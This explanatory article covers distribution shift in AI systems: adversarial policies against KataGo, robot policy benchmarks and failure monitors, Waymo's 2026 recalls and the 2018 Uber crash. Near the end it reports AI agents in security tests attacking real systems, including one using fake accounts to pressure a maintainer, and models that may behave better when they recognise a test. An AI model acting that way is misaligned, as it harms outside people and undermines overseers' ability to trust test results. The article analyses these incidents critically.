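| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

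Training on attack positions protected KataGo almost completely against the original adversary, and the nine rounds of retraining protected it against nearly all the attacks it had trained on. Neither reliably protected it against new attacks. Most of these again captured a ring-shaped group, with changes a human would find minor. The defences did make attacks harder. The attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096.

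In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as retraining against them. But an attacker needs only one that works, and the 81% attack took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if researchers can find ways to generate them with less computation.

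A human expert reproduced several attacks on the defended programs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a March 2024 win against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which was playing with almost no search. According to the site, the attack requires more precision when the program searches more, and people find this difficult to learn.

The vision transformer's losses are evidence against convolution as the main cause. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails on large groups. Self-play remains a likely cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its mistakes.

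Other kinds of Go player can also rely on local patterns. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether a language model that plays Go could recognise a move that threatens to capture a group on the next turn. The test used 1,000 pairs of similar positions in which the same move made such a threat in only one of the two. The model was right about both positions in only 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it found a threat in both. It seems to have recognised that a group looked in danger without checking whether the move threatened it.

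### Average strength and worst-case strength

A program's overall win rate depends on which opponents it meets. Suppose a program wins 90% of its games against ordinary opponents but only 3% against one unusual strategy. If that strategy comes up once in 1,000 games, the program's overall win rate is still 89.9%, but an opponent who knows the strategy can use it in every game and hold the program to 3%.

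Game theorists measure worst-case weakness by exploitability, which is how much the players could gain on average if each in turn switched to the best possible reply to the others. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for n players as

e(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ max_π′ uᵢ(π′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ]

Here π is the set of strategies the players use, π₋ᵢ is the strategies of everyone except player i, and uᵢ is player i's average payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, two players who always choose rock draw every game, so neither looks weaker. But either could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 1. If both choose each move with equal probability, neither can gain by switching, and the exploitability is 0.

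Computers can calculate the best reply to a program's strategy exactly in small games, but not in Go. Training an adversary against a Go program therefore gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the program is. If the adversary fails, a better one may still exist.

Newer game-playing agents show the same gap between average and worst-case strength. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), a study of a digital card game, agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers trained only one such opponent per agent.

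Cooperative policies can fail in a similar way. A partner can always ruin a cooperative game by refusing to play, so *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) searched only for difficult partners whose behaviour would make sense alongside some other player. In a coin-collecting game, an agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with one of these partners. It had learned to rely on the two players always moving around each other clockwise.

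## Robot policies tested under changed conditions

Most of the evidence about policies so far comes from games and small simulated bodies. Researchers have also begun testing vision-language-action models, which control robots from written instructions, under changed conditions. In simulation, policies that almost always succeed under standard conditions fail in about a third of runs when a camera moves, an object shifts or something goes wrong partway through the task. Tests on physical robots are fewer and smaller, but they also show policies failing more often when conditions change.

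### What a high benchmark score can hide

OpenVLA, an openly available model, is an example of how developers usually build these policies. Its developers joined image encoders to Llama 2 7B, a language model, and trained the combined network by behaviour cloning on more than 970,000 recorded runs by several kinds of robot. They divided the range of each part of an action into 256 intervals, and the network predicts the right interval much as a language model predicts the next word. Developers then finetune the model on demonstrations of the tasks it will perform.

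LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, has 40 tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of alphabet soup in a basket. A researcher finetunes a policy on demonstrations of these tasks and runs it many times on each task. The score is the share of runs that meet the simulator's goal condition before time runs out. The test scenes closely resemble the demonstrations, so the score mostly measures performance on familiar inputs.

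A policy could do well on such a test without reading the instruction or looking for the can. If the can is always in roughly the same place, and that scene always comes with the same instruction, the policy can do just as well by recognising the scene and repeating the usual movement. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that scores above 90% largely reflect this kind of rote memorisation.

Its successor, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), reports examples of policies making the original grasping movement after the researchers had replaced or removed the object. Policies also moved in nearly the same way when meaningless text replaced the instruction, and reached for the usual place after the object had moved. According to the paper, these examples do not establish memorisation as the cause. A policy might instead reach for the wrong place because its image features hardly change when the object moves.

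### Which changes hurt most

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows the average fall in success for the ten models and the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate version of OpenVLA.

| Change | Average fall, in points | OpenVLA-OFT's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97.1% |
| Camera position or angle | 62 | 59.7% |
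| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 37.2% |
| Blur and other image noise | 40 | 76.7% |
| Object layout | 30 | 77.1% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5% |
| Background | 23 | 92.4% |

Some of the changes moved the camera to twice its usual distance or as much as 75° around the scene. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but that hardly fits the largest ones. If the demonstrations all begin from much the same pose, the effect of changing the starting pose is less surprising, because a different pose puts the policy in unfamiliar states before it has made any mistake.

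A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a great deal when the outside camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of these runs, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8%. Three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs when the researchers blacked out the outside camera. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero. Several models performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target object had moved.

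The small effect of rewording could mean that the models processed the new wording correctly or that they didn't use the instruction at all. To find out, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often as before on the tasks that vary the object, and did substantially worse only on long tasks. The researchers then kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object in it, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the runs they examined, the arm reached for the original object.

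The models do respond to language in some tasks, though. In the final benchmark, rewording left OpenVLA-OFT's success at 99% on the tasks that vary the object but lowered it to 53% on those that vary the goal.

Two changes together did more damage than their separate effects would predict. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 71.5% of runs with noisy images and 57.3% with a moved camera. If each change cut success by the same proportion whether or not the other was present, the two together would give

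0.715 × 0.573 / 0.971 ≈ 0.42

The actual rate was 36.7%. The interaction was statistically significant for 12 of the 15 pairs.

Fei and colleagues also finetuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under changed conditions. These runs included moved cameras, about 5° away from the test positions, but no changed starting poses. The model's success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% in tests with moved cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% in tests with changed starting poses.

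### Changes before and during a run

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* has 22 static shifts, which are in place before the robot starts, and 20 runtime shifts, which happen while it works. A runtime shift might move the target object, block the camera's view or disturb the arm. The researchers tested 17 policies on eight LIBERO tasks. The table gives average success rates for seven of them.

| Policy | Standard conditions | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
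|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

Of the 17 policies, MolmoAct2 did best under static shifts and LingBot-VA did best under runtime shifts. LingBot-VA, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy are world-action models, which use predictions of how the scene will change. FastWAM had one of the highest standard scores but also one of the largest drops in score, so being a world-action model doesn't guarantee robustness. The two policies whose developers had aimed for robustness did no better than the rest.

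Some policies failed almost completely under particular changes, which the averages don't show. With one static change to how the robot carries out actions, 15 of the 17 policies had a success rate of 5% or less, while X-VLA succeeded in 71.7% of runs and LingBot-VA in 86.7%. The timing of a change also matters. LingBot-VA succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the camera had moved before the start, but in 60.8% when it moved during the run, perhaps because the robot had already done part of the task. Moving the object's target location did more harm during the run, with 29.2% success compared with 56.7% when it moved before the start.

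OpenVLA-OFT could hardly use its camera to recover when the target object moved during a run. In one test, it succeeded in 5.4% of runs with live images and in none when the researchers kept showing it the last image from before the move. Without a disturbance, live images raised success by 51.5 percentage points. Having the robot look more often did not consistently help. Across five policies and five kinds of disturbance, average success was 21.6% when the robot completed each predicted sequence of actions before looking again, 24.1% when it looked after half the sequence, and 19.2% when it looked after an eighth.

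Finetuning OpenVLA-OFT on the changed conditions from *LIBERO-Plus* did not help here. The finetuned version averaged 59.2% under static shifts and 63.8% under runtime shifts, compared with 59.3% and 64.3% for a similar version without that data. The large gain on the earlier benchmark therefore seems to have come from learning those particular changes rather than a general ability to handle new ones.

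But learning to handle one kind of change can carry over to other tasks. The researchers finetuned π0.5 on ten runs for each of eight tasks, then tested it on different tasks with the same five kinds of change. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With changed cameras, success was only 20.8% after finetuning.

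Under three combinations of shifts, each of the five policies tested succeeded in 9% to 13% of runs, although success rates stayed between about 70% and 99% under each shift alone. The low rates are close to one in eight, and there were eight tasks, so the policies may have completed one task and failed the other seven.

The combinations may also have made most of the tasks impossible. The researchers reviewed 1,648 altered tasks in six rounds to check that a robot could still do them. That review probably did not cover combinations, because 40 tasks with 42 single shifts each would already give 1,680 altered tasks.

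### Where long tasks break down

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, measured how far a robot got before it failed, which a success rate does not show. They divided simulated household tasks, such as washing lettuce and stacking bowls in a cabinet, into two or three milestones that the simulator can check. They tested GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model, on the four of 16 candidate tasks in which it succeeded in at least 12 of 20 ordinary runs. They paired every altered run with an ordinary one that had the same starting state and random seed.

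Ordinary runs succeeded 73.8% of the time. With three increasing levels of blur, success fell to 55.0%, 22.5% and zero. Wang and colleagues looked at the pairs in which the ordinary run succeeded but the blurred run failed. The share of these failures that came before the robot completed the first milestone rose from 36% to 59% to 100%, which was all 59 failures under the strongest blur.

Turning the camera by up to 6° lowered the success rate by 18.8 points, as much as the mildest blur did. But only 4 of the 21 new failures came before the first milestone, compared with 8 of 22 for the blur. These counts are small, but they fit the idea that strong blur stops a policy at once, while a slightly wrong view lets it start the task and fail later. The first missed milestone shows only roughly where a failure began, because the error that caused it may have come earlier.

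The success rate was the same after the smallest camera change, but 8 of 80 pairs had different outcomes, with four new failures and four new successes. Some runs were probably close enough to failure that any small difference could decide them, so the new successes do not mean that a tilted camera helps.

These results cover one policy in simulation. Wang and colleagues considered two other policies, but those succeeded in only 1 and 2 of 40 ordinary runs, so there was little room for a shift to lower their success rates.

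### Tests on physical robots

*SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting robot failures, summarises earlier evaluations in which leading models succeeded on 80% to 90% of familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% of new ones. The lower figures are for new tasks, so they don't show how a moved camera or a different towel would affect performance on a familiar one.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained policies for a two-armed robot to fold a red towel and to clean up a spill. The spill demonstrations used only white and grey towels, and the robot usually failed when given a green one. It also usually failed to fold the red towel when it started out crumpled with a blue spatula beside it. The policies on the physical robot seemed more sensitive to these changes than simulated policies were to a camera raised by 10 cm, though the changes were too different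 for a close comparison.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested both settings. In simulation, π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, was most fragile when they disturbed its actions. Noise of 2.5% of the largest possible action value lowered its success rate to 52.4%, and 5% made it fail completely. They attribute this to compounding error.

They then trained policies against worst-case action noise and altered inputs, and tested them on a physical arm under four kinds of disturbance. With 25 demonstrations, their method's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's, so π0 succeeded in at most 34.4% of those runs. With 100 demonstrations, the lead was 30 points, so π0 succeeded in at most 70%.

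Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *VLS*, argue that a policy that fails near an obstacle or on a raised surface has often already learned the movements it needs. In their method, a separate vision-language model writes a formula that scores proposed movements for the new scene, and the formula's gradient steers the policy's actions as it generates them. This raised success on *LIBERO-PRO* by up to 13 points without retraining. They also report that the method worked on a physical arm with unfamiliar objects and positions.

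None of these studies repeated a simulated benchmark's full set of shifts on a physical robot, so the performance drops in simulation and on physical robots are not directly comparable. In both settings, though, small changes can cause large drops.

A physical robot can do very well in a prepared setting. When Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model in November 2026, it reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is good evidence that the system can do that job with those parts in that place, but by itself it doesn't show how well the system would work with other parts, with another camera position or when a worker bumps the robot's arm. In simulation, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% under standard conditions but 64.6% under runtime shifts.

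A factory may not need that kind of robustness, because engineers can control the lighting, the cameras and the position of the parts. But if a robot handled one part a minute, a 96% success rate would mean about 19 failures in eight hours that someone would have to notice.

### Monitors that watch for failure

A runtime monitor scores a policy's behaviour at every step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The monitor in *SAFE* uses the policy's internal features, taken from its last layer. A small network g turns the features eₖ at step k into a number, and the monitor adds these up:

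sₜ = Σₖ σ(g(eₖ)), summing over all steps k up to t

Here σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The small network learns from successful and failed runs on several tasks. Someone has to label whether each run succeeded, but not when it went wrong.

The alarm sounds when the score sₜ exceeds μₜ + hₜ, where μₜ is the typical score of successful runs at step t and hₜ is a margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin so that, for example, at most 15% of successful runs ever cause an alarm. Distribution shift can break this guarantee, as it can with images.

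Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, needs no examples of failure. One version learns to transform familiar observations into values that resemble draws from a standard normal distribution. An unfamiliar observation should give values far from zero, so the score is the sum of their squares. The threshold again varies over time.

Other monitors sample several actions and measure how much they differ. A wide spread suggests uncertainty, but a policy that has memorised where the can usually stands might produce almost identical samples and still be wrong. The table gives AUROC values from *SAFE* for separating failed runs from successful ones. *SAFE* adapted the FAIL-Detect score to learn from failures as well as successes.

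| What the monitor uses | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Physical arm, seen tasks | Physical arm, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 | not tested | not tested |
| Distance to stored features | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Adapted FAIL-Detect score | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Small network trained on features | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

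On unseen tasks with the physical arm, even the best monitor did little better than guessing. The researchers suggest this is because the physical tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. The false alarm rate for unseen tasks also exceeded the chosen rate in three of the five test sets.

Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures a monitor catches and the share of successes it does not flag. The best scoring method in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on physical robots. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy a user could expect, because the best method differed between settings and a user would have to choose one in advance.

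Their monitors also had trouble in new physical conditions. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, most scores became less accurate, and in some cases the monitors flagged most runs as failures, including nearly all the successful ones. Thresholds set on successful runs from the new conditions worked better, but a robot has no such runs when it first meets an unexpected situation. Some of the false alarms were arguably reasonable, since many successful runs were slow or jerky.

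An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. The FAIL-Detect scores usually flagged a failure before a successful run would have ended. Another method, which compares 256 sampled actions at each step, usually flagged failures only after that point, and it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for the FAIL-Detect scores.

The feature-based monitor in *SAFE* added less than a millisecond to each step and often raised an alarm before a person watching the recording thought the robot needed help. For one policy in simulation, it had predicted 40% of the failures after only one step. An alarm that early is unlikely to be a response to a mistake, so the monitor had probably learned to recognise tasks or starting scenes in which the policy often fails.

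After an alarm, the robot still needs a safe response. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested three responses to runtime shifts with five policies. Pausing raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of them, bringing them close to their undisturbed scores, but lowered it by 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT. Pausing may work mainly because many disturbances are temporary, and it probably wouldn't help if someone had moved the target permanently. Returning the arm to its earlier pose made little difference to the same four policies, and replaying the movements from an undisturbed run lowered average success for all five.

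## Driverless cars and software agents in conditions they were not prepared for

Unlike a laboratory robot, which researchers can pause when something goes wrong, a driverless taxi on a freeway has to deal with whatever it meets. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, filed at least four US safety recalls in 2026 because its cars had responded badly to floods, roadworks or people directing traffic. That year, Anthropic and the UK government's AI testers also described software agents that had attacked real systems during security tests.

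### Floods, cones and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The Washington Times (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away without injuring anyone.

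Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles but kept them on the road, because it owns them all and can change their software or limit where they drive. It first used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when flooding was more likely. Two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributed the suspension to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas, so the earlier limits may not have been enough.

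NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 more incidents at freeway roadworks. In six of them, in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. From 16 June it installed software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June.

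The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to a later recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). For now, Waymo's remedy is to keep its driverless cars off freeways.

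Waymo filed another recall the same day, 19 November, for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer, and there was a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo had finished updating the fleet for this problem on 6 November.

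| Recall filed | Problem | Vehicles recalled | Events described |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 |
| June | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 |
| November | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 |
| November | Traffic directed by hand | 4,488 | 1 collision |

Before the November recalls, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, effective 11 November. The DMV told the Associated Press that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active construction zones (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). It also cited a car that tried on 6 November to get past highway patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other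 markets too.

Reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls covered. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that gives 3,871. That is the June figure, which counted only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a driver. Rivers gives 4,488, which includes the sixth generation, and Wilkins's "over 4,400" is consistent with that.

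Sources differ on the date of the DMV's main example, in which three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The Associated Press dates it to 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which would better fit the three entries on 9 November. But KQED also places the traffic break in that week, so its dates may be imprecise. If the Associated Press is right, the Burlingame cars were probably among the eight events before the update. In either case, the recall report describes three entries after the update.

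### What the recalls leave unexplained

The field for the cause of the defect is blank in both the flood report and the June construction report. A driverless car relies on cameras and other sensors, maps, networks that recognise objects and predict their movements, software that plans a path, and people who can help remotely. A mistake in any of these could put a car in a closed lane, so a recall is not evidence that a network was confident and wrong.

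In the flood, recognition seems to have worked, because the car detected the water and slowed down, but the system then chose the wrong response. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might not have helped, since the system already had the warning it needed. Waymo explained in its NHTSA filing that, in the construction zones, the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. Failing to recognise a zone could well be a result of distribution shift, but the system could prioritise the wrong hazard even if every network had labelled the scene correctly.

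It's also unclear how unfamiliar these scenes were. Cones are common on American roads, and Waymo's training data must contain many of them. A particular arrangement may have been rare, such as a gap wide enough to drive through. The hidden officer may have been a problem of memory, since a single camera image no longer showed the person whose instruction still applied. A traffic break is more likely to have been an out-of-distribution input. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by one after moving to California, but slowing down and staying behind the police anyway.

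Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, asks whether the repairs failed because of end-to-end learning, in which a single trained system produces the driving plan from the sensor data. Engineers can't simply correct the rule for cones in such a system, and retraining it on one kind of closure may not help with another. This would resemble the robot policy that improved on the changes it was trained on and on few others. Waymo has not published enough to show whether end-to-end learning is the cause.

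The repairs may also have reduced the problem without ending it. The 13 events in spring fell within 38 days, and the 11 in autumn within 40, so the number of events per day hardly changed. But the fleet had grown, and the categories "construction zone" and "closed lane" may not match exactly. The reports also don't give the number of closures that cars passed correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate.

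The events came in clusters. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a gap in the cones that misleads one car will probably mislead the next one too. Human drivers also make mistakes at confusing roadworks, but they differ more from one another, so the next driver is less likely to repeat the mistake.

### Waymo's crash record

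Waymo replied that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries, and called the recalls standard steps in its approach to safety. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company also called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers, over the miles its cars have driven without a person at the wheel.

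If those figures are right, they are strong evidence that the cars are safer than people on the roads where they mostly drive. But like a Go program's win rate, they are averages that can hide a rare weakness. Suppose that human drivers have the same crash risk on every mile, and that a driverless car has 95% less risk than a human on ordinary miles but ten times as much in closed lanes. If one mile in 10,000 is in a closed lane, the car's risk relative to a human's is

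0.9999 × 0.05 + 0.0001 × 10 ≈ 0.051

so the car is still about 95% safer overall. Waymo can therefore be right about its average while the DMV is right about construction zones. The people most exposed to the weakness are road workers, who rely on the cones to keep traffic out. The absence of collisions in 24 events is reassuring but can't rule out a serious risk, since a crash in one entry out of ten would still leave an 8% chance of seeing none in 24.

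### A pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

The public knows far more about what the software did in an Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's outputs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk.

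The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. Firm braking could have stopped it in about 28 metres, but the software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching several times. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

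The changes of label did harm because the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions but discarded them whenever the label changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and often assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It therefore kept discarding the best evidence that the woman was crossing, which was that she had been moving sideways for several seconds.

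The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second while it checked the hazard, because false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary braking. That concern is reasonable when real emergencies are rare, but here the delay used up nearly all the remaining time. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The person at the wheel, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named this failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

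The labels kept changing rather than settling on one confident error, which is closer to what one would hope to see from an unsure network. The rest of the system had no good way to use that uncertainty, such as slowing down for an object it could not identify. The NTSB's timeline lists labels and predicted paths but not probabilities, so it can't show how confident each classification was. Still, a similar timeline for one of Waymo's closed-lane events would show whether the software had missed the cones or had recognised them and driven on.

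### Agents told that they were in a simulation

A software agent is a language model that carries out a task by running programs, visiting websites and using other tools. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned, concluding that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

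Distribution shift offers a plausible explanation. If a model has practised on many exercises described as simulations, and the description was always true, then believing it was a good rule during training. Like the light that comes on when a driver brakes, the description was reliable only under the original conditions. Suppose that one exercise in 1,000 is secretly real, and that the model then sees evidence 20 times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. The chance that the system is real rises only to

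20 / (20 + 999) ≈ 2%

A model could therefore notice the evidence, weigh it correctly and still conclude that it was probably in a simulation.

Even a 2% chance of attacking a real organisation may be a good reason to stop. If the harm would be 100 times as large as the benefit of finishing the exercise, the expected harm is twice the benefit. A mistaken belief therefore doesn't fully explain the recklessness. The model must also have given little weight to the consequences of being wrong.

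In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, this should have lowered the attack rate, but the rate did not fall.

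The result counts against the simplest explanation, but it has at least two possible interpretations. The model may have believed the statement and attacked anyway, or it may have taken the statement as part of the exercise, since a realistic test would also include a claim that its target was real. An attack rate alone can't distinguish these. When the institute asked the model about such an attack separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful, so it had the relevant knowledge but failed to act on it during the task. Shah and colleagues' follower agent similarly had the information it needed to stop, and it kept its skills while doing the wrong thing.

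One could still call this distribution shift, because a question about an attack and a long technical task are very different inputs. A model might have learned caution mainly in conversations and persistence mainly in tasks. But almost any failure outside training can be described this way afterwards, so the explanation is informative only if it predicts something. For example, it might predict that training on tasks where the right action is to stop would lower the attack rate in new tasks, including ones that look nothing like a security exercise.

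Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may depend on recognising a test. The replay doesn't directly explain Anthropic's four incidents, which happened in other tests. The institute's original test ran with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse off, so it shows what the model could do in that setting, not how often customers would see such behaviour.

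### Keeping to a declared domain

A developer that can't make a system reliable everywhere can limit where it operates. A driverless car's operational design domain describes the conditions the car is meant to handle, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Regulators can make this domain part of a permit. For example, after the California DMV agreed to a larger domain for Waymo in November 2025, Waymo asked the state's public utilities regulator in *Advice Letter 0004* to approve a revised passenger safety plan.

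Shrinking the domain in which the cars operate is often the quickest remedy. Waymo did this on the day of the San Antonio flood, before it had improved how the cars respond to water. NHTSA accepted the restriction as an interim step but required an amended report describing the final remedy. The freeway pause works the same way. It makes trips slower, but cars that stay off freeways can't mishandle a closed freeway lane.

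The approach works less well for conditions that appear without warning. A traffic break or flash flood that starts during a trip can't be excluded on a map the way a freeway can. The car must then recognise that it has left its domain, which again requires detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A domain can also conflict with other instructions. Hogan asks what a car should do if the police direct it onto a freeway where it is not allowed to drive.

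For a software agent, the equivalent of a domain is a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from outside systems. In Anthropic's tests, the models had a description of the sandbox, but the barrier was missing. Unlike a description, a working network block can stop an agent that misjudges where it is, because the block doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

### Stopping and asking for help

When a driverless car can't continue, it is supposed to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping somewhere safe. This is simple on a quiet street, but a car stopped in a freeway lane is a hazard, and one stopped at a busy junction can block buses and fire engines.

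Pulling over is a sensible default after a side impact, but even that short movement can be the wrong choice if the software has misidentified the collision. In October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall report the following month, the taxi's software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her forward.

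A car can also request help from a person. Waymo's June remedy, for example, allowed more remote assistance for cars that had entered a freeway construction zone. This helps only if someone or something notices the problem. If the car's software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it has no basis for requesting help. The runtime monitors tested on robots often missed failures in unfamiliar tasks.

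Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo cars stopped in the road (Fox Business published a photograph of one in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*). Waymo said in a blog post that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests rose so sharply that replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

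Staffing for an average day is not enough, because cars' requests for help are not independent. A power cut or a storm affects the whole fleet at once. Suppose 500 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute. Ten helpers sharing those 50 requests an hour would each be busy for only about five minutes an hour. If all 500 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits about 50 minutes.

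California now sets time limits for some of these situations. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. If officials send an electronic request to clear an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The rule should help firefighters, but a company can't order a car to drive away if it stopped because its software couldn't determine how to proceed.

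A software agent can usually stop more easily than a driverless car, since most software tasks can wait. But it may already have sent a message or changed another organisation's files, and shutting it down doesn't undo that. Requiring a person's approval before such actions would help, but if thousands of agents asked at once, that person could face a flood of requests, as Waymo's helpers did.

### Gradual release and incident reports

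Companies also release systems in stages so that problems appear while few people are exposed. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes how Waymo tested its cars on closed courses and then in phases on public roads. Waymo opened freeways to passengers around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in 2025, years after it began driverless rides on city streets.

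A trial can miss a rare failure because it is too short. If a failure happens on average three times per million miles, and failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in a million miles is e⁻³, or about 5%. A million miles without a failure is therefore still compatible with a rate of nearly three per million. At that rate, a fleet that drives four million miles a week would have about 12 failures a week. This estimate applies to later driving only if the mix of conditions is the same as in the trial, which is unlikely when a company expands to cities with different weather and roadworks.

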